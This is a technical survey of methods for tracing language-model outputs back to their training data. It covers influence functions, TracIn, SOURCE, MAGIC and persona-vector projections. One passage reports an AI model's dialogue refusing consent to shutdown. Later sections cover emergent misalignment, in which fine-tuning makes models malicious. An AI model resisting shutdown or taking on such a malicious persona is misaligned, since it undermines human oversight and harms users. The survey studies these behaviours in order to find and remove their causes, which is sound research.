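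Once computing the curvature takes little compute, most of the remaining work is computing the training gradients. Searching the whole corpus requires a gradient for every text in it, which takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues found two ways to reduce this. One was to run a word-matching search and score only the 10,000 best matches, but this misses texts that influence the model without sharing the query's words. The other was to compress the gradients of many queries until they all fit in memory, then compare each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. This handles dozens of queries with the compute otherwise needed for one, but any query added later requires another pass through the corpus.

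### Storing gradients instead of recomputing them

Storing the training gradients would avoid computing them a second time, but one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Random projection makes storage possible by multiplying each gradient by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. The dot product of two short lists is close to the dot product of the original gradients, as long as the lists are not too short.

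TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea and then estimates the curvature from the short lists, whose curvature matrix is small enough to invert. LoGra, from Choe and colleagues, reduces the memory and computation the projection needs. An ordinary random matrix that reduced the 16.8 million weights of a 4,096-by-4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers would need 69 billion entries. LoGra shortens the activations and the backpropagated gradients separately, each from 4,096 numbers to 64, and multiplies the results to get 4,096 numbers. Its two projection matrices have about half a million entries in total.

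Success in a small search may not carry over to a large one. Chang and colleagues tested their copy of TRAK on finding sentences that state a given fact. With 300 distractors per fact, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 out of a possible 1, similar to the figure Park and colleagues had reported. When it searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in the dataset, it scored 0.001. Chang and colleagues attributed most of this failure to two choices in TRAK's design. It computes gradients of a margin between the right output and its alternatives, corrected per text rather than per token, and it does not adjust for the size of each gradient.

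Their own method, TrackStar, starts from the gradient of the ordinary loss. It divides each parameter's gradient by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the training software already records, so that a few extreme parameters do not dominate. It then projects the result down to a vector of 65,536 numbers, applies a curvature correction, and scales every vector to the same length so that only its direction counts. Without that scaling, long irrelevant passages with large gradients often rank near the top.

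TrackStar estimates the curvature correction partly from the gradients of the queries, which share a template such as "is located in the following country". The correction therefore treats directions common to all the queries as having high curvature and reduces their contribution. The table shows how each correction affected the Wikipedia search.

| Corrections | Finding sentences that state the fact | Change in probability of the right answer |
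|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Equal length | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Equal length and typical gradient size | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Equal length and curvature | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| All three | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| All three, with curvature partly from the queries (TrackStar) | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Scaling to equal length makes the largest difference, although the derivation does not require it. It discards information about how much an example changes the model, so TrackStar's scores rank examples but do not predict the size of any change. Chang and colleagues were surprised that scaling raised the values in the right-hand column, because it penalises examples that affect everything, and those should affect the query too. They conclude that the corrections mostly remove noise.

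The index for C4's 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes, about 240 kilobytes per passage. Longer lists would have further improved the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the researchers ran out of memory.

In September 2026 Heo and colleagues reduced storage further by keeping one bit for each number. Their method, EOGP, uses the directions from EK-FAC to pick out the parts of a gradient that matter most for influence, then adjusts those directions to fit the actual training gradients. It stores only the sign of each resulting number, plus one shared scale for each part of the network. The query keeps its full precision. One-bit storage fits 16 times as many numbers in the same space, and on a 7-billion-parameter model the benefit of the extra numbers outweighed the loss of precision.

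They tested EOGP against retraining on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using the linear datamodeling score. With 96 kilobytes per example, EOGP beat every competing compression method, including LoGra, even when the competitors had 1,536 kilobytes. For a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, each example needs about 116 kilobytes, compared with 62 gigabytes for the full gradient, and takes a quarter of a second to process on one B200 chip. At that speed, processing C4 would take one chip almost three years and require about 42 terabytes of storage, so a full search of pretraining data would still be a substantial project.

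The evidence from the larger models is indirect. Retraining them was too expensive, so Heo and colleagues measured how closely the compressed rankings matched those from uncompressed EK-FAC. On GPT-2, methods that agreed better with EK-FAC also tended to predict the results of retraining better. But if EK-FAC's rankings are wrong for a 32-billion-parameter model, compressed rankings that match them will be wrong too.

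### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids the Hessian altogether. The method makes many slightly different copies of the finished model and records how the losses vary among them. If the copies that do worse on a training example also tend to do worse on the query, then the two depend on the same features of the parameters, and giving the example more weight should help the query. The formula is

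influence of z on f = −Cov(ℓ(z, θ), f(θ))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise and fall together. To make the copies, the software continues training the finished model in small steps, adds random noise to each step, and pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. This pull keeps the copies from drifting away along flat directions, so those directions don't cause division by zero.

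In the toy model, without the extra pull, this procedure would scatter θ around 4 with a variance of ¼. The formula then predicts that removing the 10 changes the test loss by −2.97. This is close to the influence function's −3 but still far from the true −2, because both formulas measure a rate of change while the example still has its full weight. The Bayesian version solves the singular Hessian problem and accounts for some of the curvature that a straight line misses, but it still estimates the effect of a complete removal from a small change, so the result is not exact.

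EK-FAC needs a lot of computation to prepare, but then handles many queries efficiently. The Bayesian method needs no preparation, but it runs every training text and every query through each copy of the model. With 1,000 copies and a million training texts, that is a billion evaluations. The method therefore suits a few queries over a limited set of data. It also suits questions about individual tokens, because the same runs yield the influence of every token on every other. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the most strongly linked tokens included translations such as "She" and "elle", and pairs such as "3" and "three".

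The method works on any kind of layer, whereas EK-FAC covers only some, and it often beat EK-FAC in the paper's retraining tests. But sampling well around a large network is hard, and no firm theory guides the choice of how far the copies may move from the original. This distance is part of the definition of the influence being measured, so two researchers who choose different distances could get different answers without either making an error.

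### Larger models and more abstract influence

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic brought influence functions to large language models. They used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest earlier application had been to image models with 300 million. For most of their queries, they scanned at least 10 million pretraining sequences.

One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal asks its crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. These sequences shared few words with the query. This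 kind of role-playing seemed to come mainly from descriptions of similar behaviour. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of imitation rather than planning.

The influence was also spread thinly. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries with plotted distributions had a sequence that scored above 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. On these figures, a developer tracing an output to its training data would find many documents that each contributed a little, rather than a single source.

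A training sequence showed significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. So "Canberra is the capital of Australia" should have almost no influence on how a model completes "The capital of Australia is". Someone tracing a false statement could miss texts that make the same claim in the reverse order, though if the estimate is right, those texts did little to cause the error.

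These findings are three years old, and later work has only partly filled their gaps. The outputs came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the models studied, while the scores covered only pretraining data. The researchers also set aside sequences whose influence came from a few tokens, because these tended to look irrelevant. They did not know whether such sequences were errors of the method or real effects.

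### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

A search that covers only part of the corpus can miss the most influential text. Chang and colleagues avoided this by scoring every passage in C4, which has over 160 billion tokens, for thousands of queries. They also looked more closely at TrackStar's top ten passages, which helps explain why the passages that influence an answer often don't state the fact.

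The share of top passages that state the fact depends on how often the fact appears. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top passages state the fact and another 40% mention at least part of one of the names. Partial matches are more common for rarer facts. For example, the model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", but the top passage was about a different man whose first name is Alemayehu, so the answer was probably a guess based on the name.

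For facts that appear more than 10,000 times, the share of top passages that state the fact falls instead. Some of these cases come from flaws in the test, such as a question about which country "City" is in. Others may reflect a weakness of looking only at the finished model. By then, the passages that taught a well-learned fact, such as that Munich is in Germany, have gradients close to zero.

Some influential passages provide one step of an inference. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Others seem to be noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and games. Even so, 51.5% of the facts were stated in at least one of their top ten passages out of 365 million.

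### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models draw on different data when they reason than when they recall. They studied Cohere's 7-billion- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. They then used EK-FAC to score 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) sampled from across pretraining. They could not use many more than 80 questions per model because the gradients of all the questions had to fit in memory during a single pass.

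Each factual question had a mostly separate set of influential documents. For mathematical questions of the same type, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence the others similarly, even though the questions used different numbers. The researchers then checked whether the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question contained its answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
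|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search of the sample found documents containing steps of the solution, but none of them ranked in the top 500. The high-ranking documents more often showed a method. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of code, were about ten times as common among the top-ranked documents as in the training data.

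Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents rather than retrieving worked answers. When they repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, the shared pattern of influence mostly disappeared. A competing explanation, which they acknowledge, is that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed a few rare documents that contain the answers and have far more influence than those it included. They think this is unlikely for sums on small numbers, and the relevance of the documents they found supports that view, but only a search of the full corpus could rule it out.

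The estimates also combine query gradients from fine-tuned models with document gradients and curvature from the base models, which leaves out whatever fine-tuning contributed. To check that the scores reflected some causal effect, Ruis and colleagues ran a separate test on fine-tuning data. They removed the highest-scoring documents, retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, and saw its accuracy fall significantly more than when they removed the same number at random or by gradient similarity. They did not retrain on altered pretraining data.

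If their conclusion holds, tracing a wrong sum requires a different search from tracing a wrong date. A wrong date may come from a document that states or suggests the error. The documents ranked as most influential on a wrong sum will probably be arithmetic lessons, most of them correct, and deleting them would be more likely to damage the model's arithmetic than to repair it.

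## Estimating influence along the course of training

The influence-function formula uses gradients and curvature from the finished model, so it does not account for when each example appeared in training. Timing matters because later steps can undo the effects of earlier ones, and training often has several stages. Methods that follow the course of training are designed to capture these effects, but they need more storage and usually more computation.

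### How the finished model can hide a cause

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². θ starts at 0, and the model trains on three numbers, one at a time, with a learning rate of 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway towards the number. If the numbers come in the order 8, 0, 0, θ goes to 4, 2 and 1. If the 8 comes last, θ stays at 0 for two steps and ends at 4. Without the step on the 8, θ would have ended at 0 in both cases, so the same example contributed 1 to the final value when it came first and 4 when it came last.

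The influence function gets this backwards, predicting that removing the 8 would lower θ by 2.33 if the 8 came first and by 1.33 if it came last. The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the average loss. When θ has moved away from the 8, the gradient on the 8 is larger, so the formula gives a larger estimated effect.

Training in stages causes the same problem on a larger scale. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that an influence function over the combined data of two stages assumes the final model is optimal for both. Fine-tuning often makes a model forget part of its earlier training, so that assumption can fail badly. Estimates made from the finished model can also understate an example's effect, as may have happened with well-learned facts in the search of C4.

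### TracIn

TracIn adds up an example's effects at several points in training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ideal version, in which the score of a training example z is the amount the loss on the query text q falls in each step that uses z, summed over training. If training uses one example at a time, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on q.

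Nobody can record this for a query that comes up after training, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z, θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(q, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ stands for the parameters at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate at that checkpoint. If q is a prompt followed by the model's bad answer, a positive score means that training on z made that answer more probable.

For example, suppose a developer has two checkpoints, the learning rate is 0.1 at both, and the gradient products are 4 at the earlier checkpoint and −1 at the later one. The score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. A step on this training example would have supported the bad answer at the earlier checkpoint and opposed it at the later one. A developer with only the later checkpoint would see −0.1 and conclude that the example did not contribute to the bad answer. The total correctly shows net support but hides the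 reversal, so the separate terms are worth keeping.

The checkpoint formula assumes that the model reads every example once between consecutive checkpoints. In pretraining, where a model may read a document only once, the formula also includes checkpoints from before the model read it. Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the score as an estimate of what the example would have done if the model had read it at each checkpoint. When the data order is known, the checkpoint nearest to when the model read the example is probably the most relevant.

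"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tested TracIn on an image classifier after giving 10% of the training images wrong labels. It ranked the images by their influence on their own loss, since a mislabelled image usually does more than any other to teach the model its wrong label. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top fifths from influence functions and another method each contained less than half. This is good evidence that TracIn finds odd examples, but weaker evidence that it finds the causes of a particular failure.

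The checkpoints also ranked different mislabelled examples highly, with more deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more trucks at a later one. In a smaller model, a checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint, because gradients shrink as the loss flattens. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly.

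TracIn handles duplicates, such as the thousand pages with the same false claim, better than methods that estimate the effect of removal, because it scores each copy by that copy's own contribution to training. However, *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that TracIn can score outliers with very large gradients too highly.

Its main weakness is that it measures only an example's immediate effect and ignores how later training changes it. In the one-parameter model, the step on the 8 raised θ by 4 whether it came first or last, so the sum of immediate effects is 4 in both orders.

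### Unrolling the training run

Unrolling takes the change an example made to θ and follows it through every later step. In the order 8, 0, 0, the step on the 8 raises θ by 4. Each later step moves θ halfway to 0, so 2 of that change remains after the next step and 1 at the end.

| Order of the data | Actual change if training skips the 8 | Influence function | TracIn, with the sign reversed | Unrolling |
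|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0 | −1 | −2.33 | −4 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 8 | −4 | −1.33 | −4 | −4 |

Unrolling is exact here because the loss is quadratic. In a neural network, it is an approximation. If training skips example z at step k, the parameters after that step differ by (η/B) ∇ℓ(z, θₖ), where B is the number of examples in the batch. Each later step multiplies the difference by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. With n later steps, the query f changes by about

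∇f · (I − ηHₙ) ⋯ (I − ηH₂)(I − ηH₁) (η/B) ∇ℓ(z, θₖ)

If the model used z more than once, the contributions add up. TracIn in effect leaves out all the factors in the middle.

Computing those factors requires the parameters at every step after the model read z. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing them for 10,000 steps at two bytes per parameter would take 160 terabytes. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model on which anyone had used exact unrolling as of 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

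### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues made unrolling practical with SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. A segment can be a whole training stage or part of one. This reduces thousands of multiplications to one formula per segment.

Over a segment of K training steps with learning rate η, an earlier change to the parameters shrinks to a fraction e^(−ηKσ) of its size along a direction with curvature σ. If ηK is 1, 0.7% of the change remains in a direction with curvature 5, while 90% remains in a direction with curvature 0.1. Fine-tuning can therefore erase most of a pretraining example's effect in high-curvature directions and almost none of it in low-curvature directions.

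For an example within the segment, SOURCE multiplies its gradient in each direction by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

When the curvature σ is high, this expression is close to 1/σ, as in an influence function. When the curvature is close to zero, the expression approaches ηK and stays finite, because a limited number of steps can move the parameters only so far in a flat direction. The formula behaves much like an influence function with damping of 1/(ηK), which developers otherwise have to choose by hand. An ordinary influence function is roughly SOURCE with a single segment.

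To trace a failure in a fine-tuned model to pretraining, SOURCE estimates an example's effect at the end of pretraining, shrinks it according to the curvature during fine-tuning, and multiplies the result by the gradient of f. The developer needs checkpoints from both stages, the learning rates and the number of steps, but not the exact position of each example. SOURCE therefore gives an example the same estimate whether it appears at the start or the end of a segment.

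Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments for most experiments. SOURCE uses EK-FAC for the curvature, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function. A version that averages the parameters within each segment takes three times as much.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures a method's accuracy as the rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour over models retrained on random subsets of the data. With checkpoints from one training run, SOURCE scored higher than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task. Its advantage was clearest where the final model was least informative. When models made only three passes through partly corrupted data, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. SOURCE also did best when a model trained on one set of images and then another, and its final behaviour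 had to be traced to the first set. The largest model had 120 million parameters, so these results do not establish how well SOURCE works for current language models.

### MAGIC

SOURCE averages over the details of a training run, whereas *MAGIC*, by Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative through the actual run. It starts with the gradient of f at the end of training and works backwards. At each step, it calculates how f changes with the weight of each example in that batch, then with the state of the model just before the step. When it reaches the beginning, it has a score for every training example.

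Working backwards through training requires the model's state at each step, including the optimiser's running averages. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduces an algorithm called REPLAY that avoids storing every state. It saves a few, reruns short stretches of training to recreate the ones in between, and deletes those after use. Storage grows as k log_k(T), where T is the number of steps and k is a number the developer chooses. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, the algorithm stores roughly 40 states and runs through training about five times.

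*MAGIC* reports that each query takes as much compute as three to five training runs. A hundred queries would take as much as hundreds of runs, whereas the compute needed for EK-FAC or TRAK hardly grows with the number of queries. Averaging a contrast over all the prompts reduces the hundred queries to one.

MAGIC keeps the starting parameters and data order fixed and predicts how a particular model would have turned out with different training data, which is usually what someone investigating a failure wants to know. Most attribution methods instead predict how a model would behave on average if someone retrained it with a new random seed. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and existing methods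 did no better than chance.

Although the derivative is exact, the predictions still get worse as more data is removed, as with influence functions. MAGIC also needs smooth training, in which small changes in the data weights don't change the derivative wildly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can fix this, but MAGIC then cannot score the data used in those steps.

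Influence seems especially hard to estimate over long runs that start early in training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to the full training run of a model with 86 million parameters, and the numbers overflowed. Limiting their size prevented the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. For a model with 152 million parameters, short continuations of 100 steps from saved checkpoints gave an LDS between 0.86 and 0.99, while comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave one near zero.

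All of these methods need the training data. They differ in what else the developer must have kept.

| Method | What to save | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Final parameters | One estimate of the curvature and one pass of gradients over the data |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their learning rates | One pass of gradients per checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints from each segment, learning rates and step counts | Three to six times an EK-FAC influence function in the tested set-ups |
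| MAGIC | Starting state, data order, settings and code that can repeat the run | Three to five training runs per query |

### Sources of error

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined the sources of error in unrolling. They left an example out of one training step, with everything else unchanged, and compared the actual effect on the final model with unrolling's estimate. Some of the error came from formulas that did not match the training procedure, and some from treating a nonlinear response as linear. Rounding and other hardware irregularities contributed little.

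The most important mismatch was the optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, in which each step depends only on the current gradient. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and uses them to scale each parameter's step. Leaving out an example changes those averages, and therefore later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of unrolling for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects for some of their models.

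| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Modelling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

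Modelling AdamW helped in every case, but an estimate can still be poor after a large relative gain. The largest relative gain was sixfold, from 0.015 to 0.090, for another small network.

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate, because larger steps take the parameters further from the point where the approximation holds, and with the number of later steps, because the errors accumulate. For examples near the end of training, the method ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly. The estimates are therefore least reliable for early examples, whose influence is also most likely to be missed when only the finished model is examined.

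Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the error for each example without retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, though only on small networks trained on digits. A developer could use the formula to discard scores that are probably wrong.

The guidelines are for choosing training data by scoring each candidate on its predicted effect K steps later. A larger K captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. On the digits, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Choosing data during training with a small or moderate K worked at least as well as choosing it afterwards from estimates over the whole run.

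Together with the short windows in *MathaMAGICal*, this suggests a way to trace failures. A developer who knows roughly when a failure appeared can measure f at a checkpoint soon afterward instead of at the end of training, and unroll only the steps in between. This gives a more reliable account of what happened around that time, but it leaves out earlier causes and doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

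### Influence that changes during training

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a reversal like the one from 4 to −1 in the TracIn example, in a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made its predictions about sparrows worse.

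Lee and colleagues measured influence at each checkpoint with the Bayesian method, which does not require a converged model. Influence peaked when the network was learning a new distinction. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar pattern over time. When they removed examples for only short periods, the removal did the most damage if it coincided with the predicted peak.

Lee and colleagues also found reversals in Pythia language models. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but they soon began to interfere with each other as the model learned to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues warn that opposite effects like these can cancel out when TracIn or SOURCE adds them up. The total may still be an accurate measure of an example's overall effect, but an example can score near zero despite having large effects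 at two different times. Their predictions are based on a theory of an idealised learner, and they acknowledge that its connection to ordinary training remains incomplete.

### Tracing a component of the model

A failure may depend on a mechanism inside the network, and attribution can trace that mechanism instead of an output. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads, which are parts of the attention layers that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, they make "B" more probable after a later "A". The query f measured how well a particular head continued such patterns, and the researchers computed EK-FAC influence using only that head's parameters. They scored all the training data from the period when the heads emerged.

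They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the emergence of the heads, and adding extra copies of those examples sped it up. Removing or copying the same number of random examples had little effect. Many of the most influential examples were repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings, which a developer cleaning a corpus might well have deleted.

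The models' ability to use earlier text in a prompt rose and fell with the strength of the heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support that ability, but they acknowledge that both could have a hidden common cause. For example, repetitive text might strengthen the heads and also train the ability in some other way.

The heads eventually reached similar strength in all the retrained models, whether the researchers had removed or added examples. In the smallest model, they kept developing even when 95% of the examples in the period of emergence had no effect on training. The influential examples were spread evenly through the data, and ones from earlier or later steps worked just as well when the researchers moved them into that period, so no special batch triggered the heads. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that giving repeated patterns more weight sped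 up the heads most when they were starting to form.

Removing influential examples may only postpone a failure. If a developer retrains without them and stops soon after the point where the failure appeared in the original run, they could wrongly conclude that the removal prevented it.

### Choosing between the finished model and the training path

If a model was trained in one stage, close to convergence, with its data in random order, an influence function on the finished model is usually the sensible choice. Following the training path requires more resources and should add little. If a model was trained in several stages and only its final parameters are available, a developer can still score the data from the last stage, but there is little reason to trust scores for earlier stages.

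SOURCE is the better choice when training had several stages or stopped early and the developer has checkpoints from each stage, with a segment boundary wherever the data or objective changed. If estimating the curvature would take too much compute, TracIn works with the same checkpoints, provided that the developer examines each checkpoint's term separately and doesn't treat the total as a prediction of the effect of removing training examples.

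MAGIC suits a developer who has one or a few queries about a short fine-tuning run and can repeat that run exactly. For a long pretraining run, the evidence favours unrolling a short window around the onset of the failure, which requires closely spaced checkpoints and a record of the data order. Developers have to decide to keep both before they know which failure they will need to trace.

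## Tracing with activations, text search and retrained subsets

A developer who kept no checkpoints, or who lacks the compute to calculate a gradient for every text in the corpus, can still look for the cause of a failure. They can compare the activations that different texts produce, search the training data for phrases from the model's output, or train many models on different subsets of the data to see which subsets affect the failure.

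### A trait as a direction in the activations

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of a few thousand activations. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait such as malice, a researcher collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. If each token had only two activations, the averages might be (3, 1) for malicious responses and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction v, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). The dot product of v with a text's activations is the text's projection, which estimates how strongly the text expresses the trait.

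In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activation space that correspond to character traits. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, contrasted the activations, and found that the resulting vectors predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. They also tested the vectors by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. Adding a vector for a misaligned persona makes the answers misaligned, and subtracting it suppresses the misalignment. Steering works mainly in a narrow band of middle layers.

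*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that the method needs coherent responses that strongly express a trait, so it may miss weaker forms of the trait in early checkpoints. Another language model usually decides which responses qualify, and it may have its own biases about what malice or flattery looks like.

To trace a trait to fine-tuning data, Chen's group used the projection difference. For a training prompt x with the response y, and the response y′ that the model would have written itself, the score is

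v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a stands for the activations, averaged over the response. Suppose the training response has a projection of 2.5. If the model's own response has a projection of 1.0, the score is 1.5, and training on the example should push the model towards the trait. If the model's own response already has a projection of 2.4, the score is only 0.1, because the example has little to teach. A simpler score, the vector filter, uses only the 2.5 and can't distinguish these cases. It is faster, though, because the model doesn't have to write a response to every training prompt. Both scores use the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset before training on it.

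### Concept Influence

These projections look very different from influence functions, but *Concept Influence*, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues published in February 2026, derives them from the same formula. Influence functions usually take the query f from a piece of text. Concept Influence takes it from a direction:

f = v · a(x, θ)

Here x is an example of the failure, such as a malicious answer from the fine-tuned model, and θ is the model's parameters. The rest of the calculation, including the gradients and the curvature correction, stays the same. The scores now estimate how much each training example strengthens the trait when the model processes x, regardless of the words in x.

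In one test, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions answered a question about revenge with advice on weapons and mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence pointed to ones about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, mostly through examples from the misaligned half of the data.

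The cheap projections follow from the full formula in four steps.

1. Treat the curvature as equal in every direction, which leaves −∇f · ∇ℓ(z), where z is the training example and ℓ is its loss.
2. Both gradients pass through the activations at the chosen layer. The score becomes −v · Mg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and M describes how a parameter change made for z carries over to x. Assume that M changes nothing, which leaves −v · g.
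3. The direction −g is the way the activations would have to move to make the training response more probable. Replace it with the difference between the activations of the training response and those of the model's own response. This gives the projection difference.
4. Drop the model's own response. This gives the vector filter.

Kowal and colleagues call the results first-order approximations, but the derivation doesn't show how large the errors are. In the test by Grosse and colleagues, the first step alone made the top results useless. The second step removes x from the formula, so the approximate scores contain no information about the prompts on which the model fails.

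The savings are large, though they differ between methods. The table gives the time to score 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1 |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 |

The advertised speed-up of over 20 times applies only to the vector filter, and Concept Influence itself saves no time. The times exclude the curvature calculation, which only the two slower methods need. At this rate, even the vector filter would take about eight months to score the 365 million passages of C4, so these methods suit fine-tuning data better than a pretraining corpus.

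To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, retrained the models without the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, and had a language model score the retrained models' answers from 0 to 100 for malice or flattery.

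Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score in every setting, and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions for both traits. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on all of them. With insecure code, Qwen's malice score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on a selected subset.

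The projections did well when the training examples resembled the failure. On bad medical advice and extreme opinions, they beat ordinary influence functions at tracing Qwen's malicious behavior. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. A typical bad example doubles a number instead of halving it when the problem says "half as many clips". That text isn't malicious, so its projection is probably close to that of a correct solution, even though training on many such texts can make a model malicious. *Concept Influence* therefore recommends gradient methods when the training data and the failure come from very different domains.

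Results on ordinary data were more mixed. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter did best. Training on only the 5% of conversations it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. Concept Influence was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data and better when they kept more than 10%.

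### Searching for the origins of a persona

If fine-tuning can activate a malicious persona so easily, the model probably learned that persona in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text it came from. They studied the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

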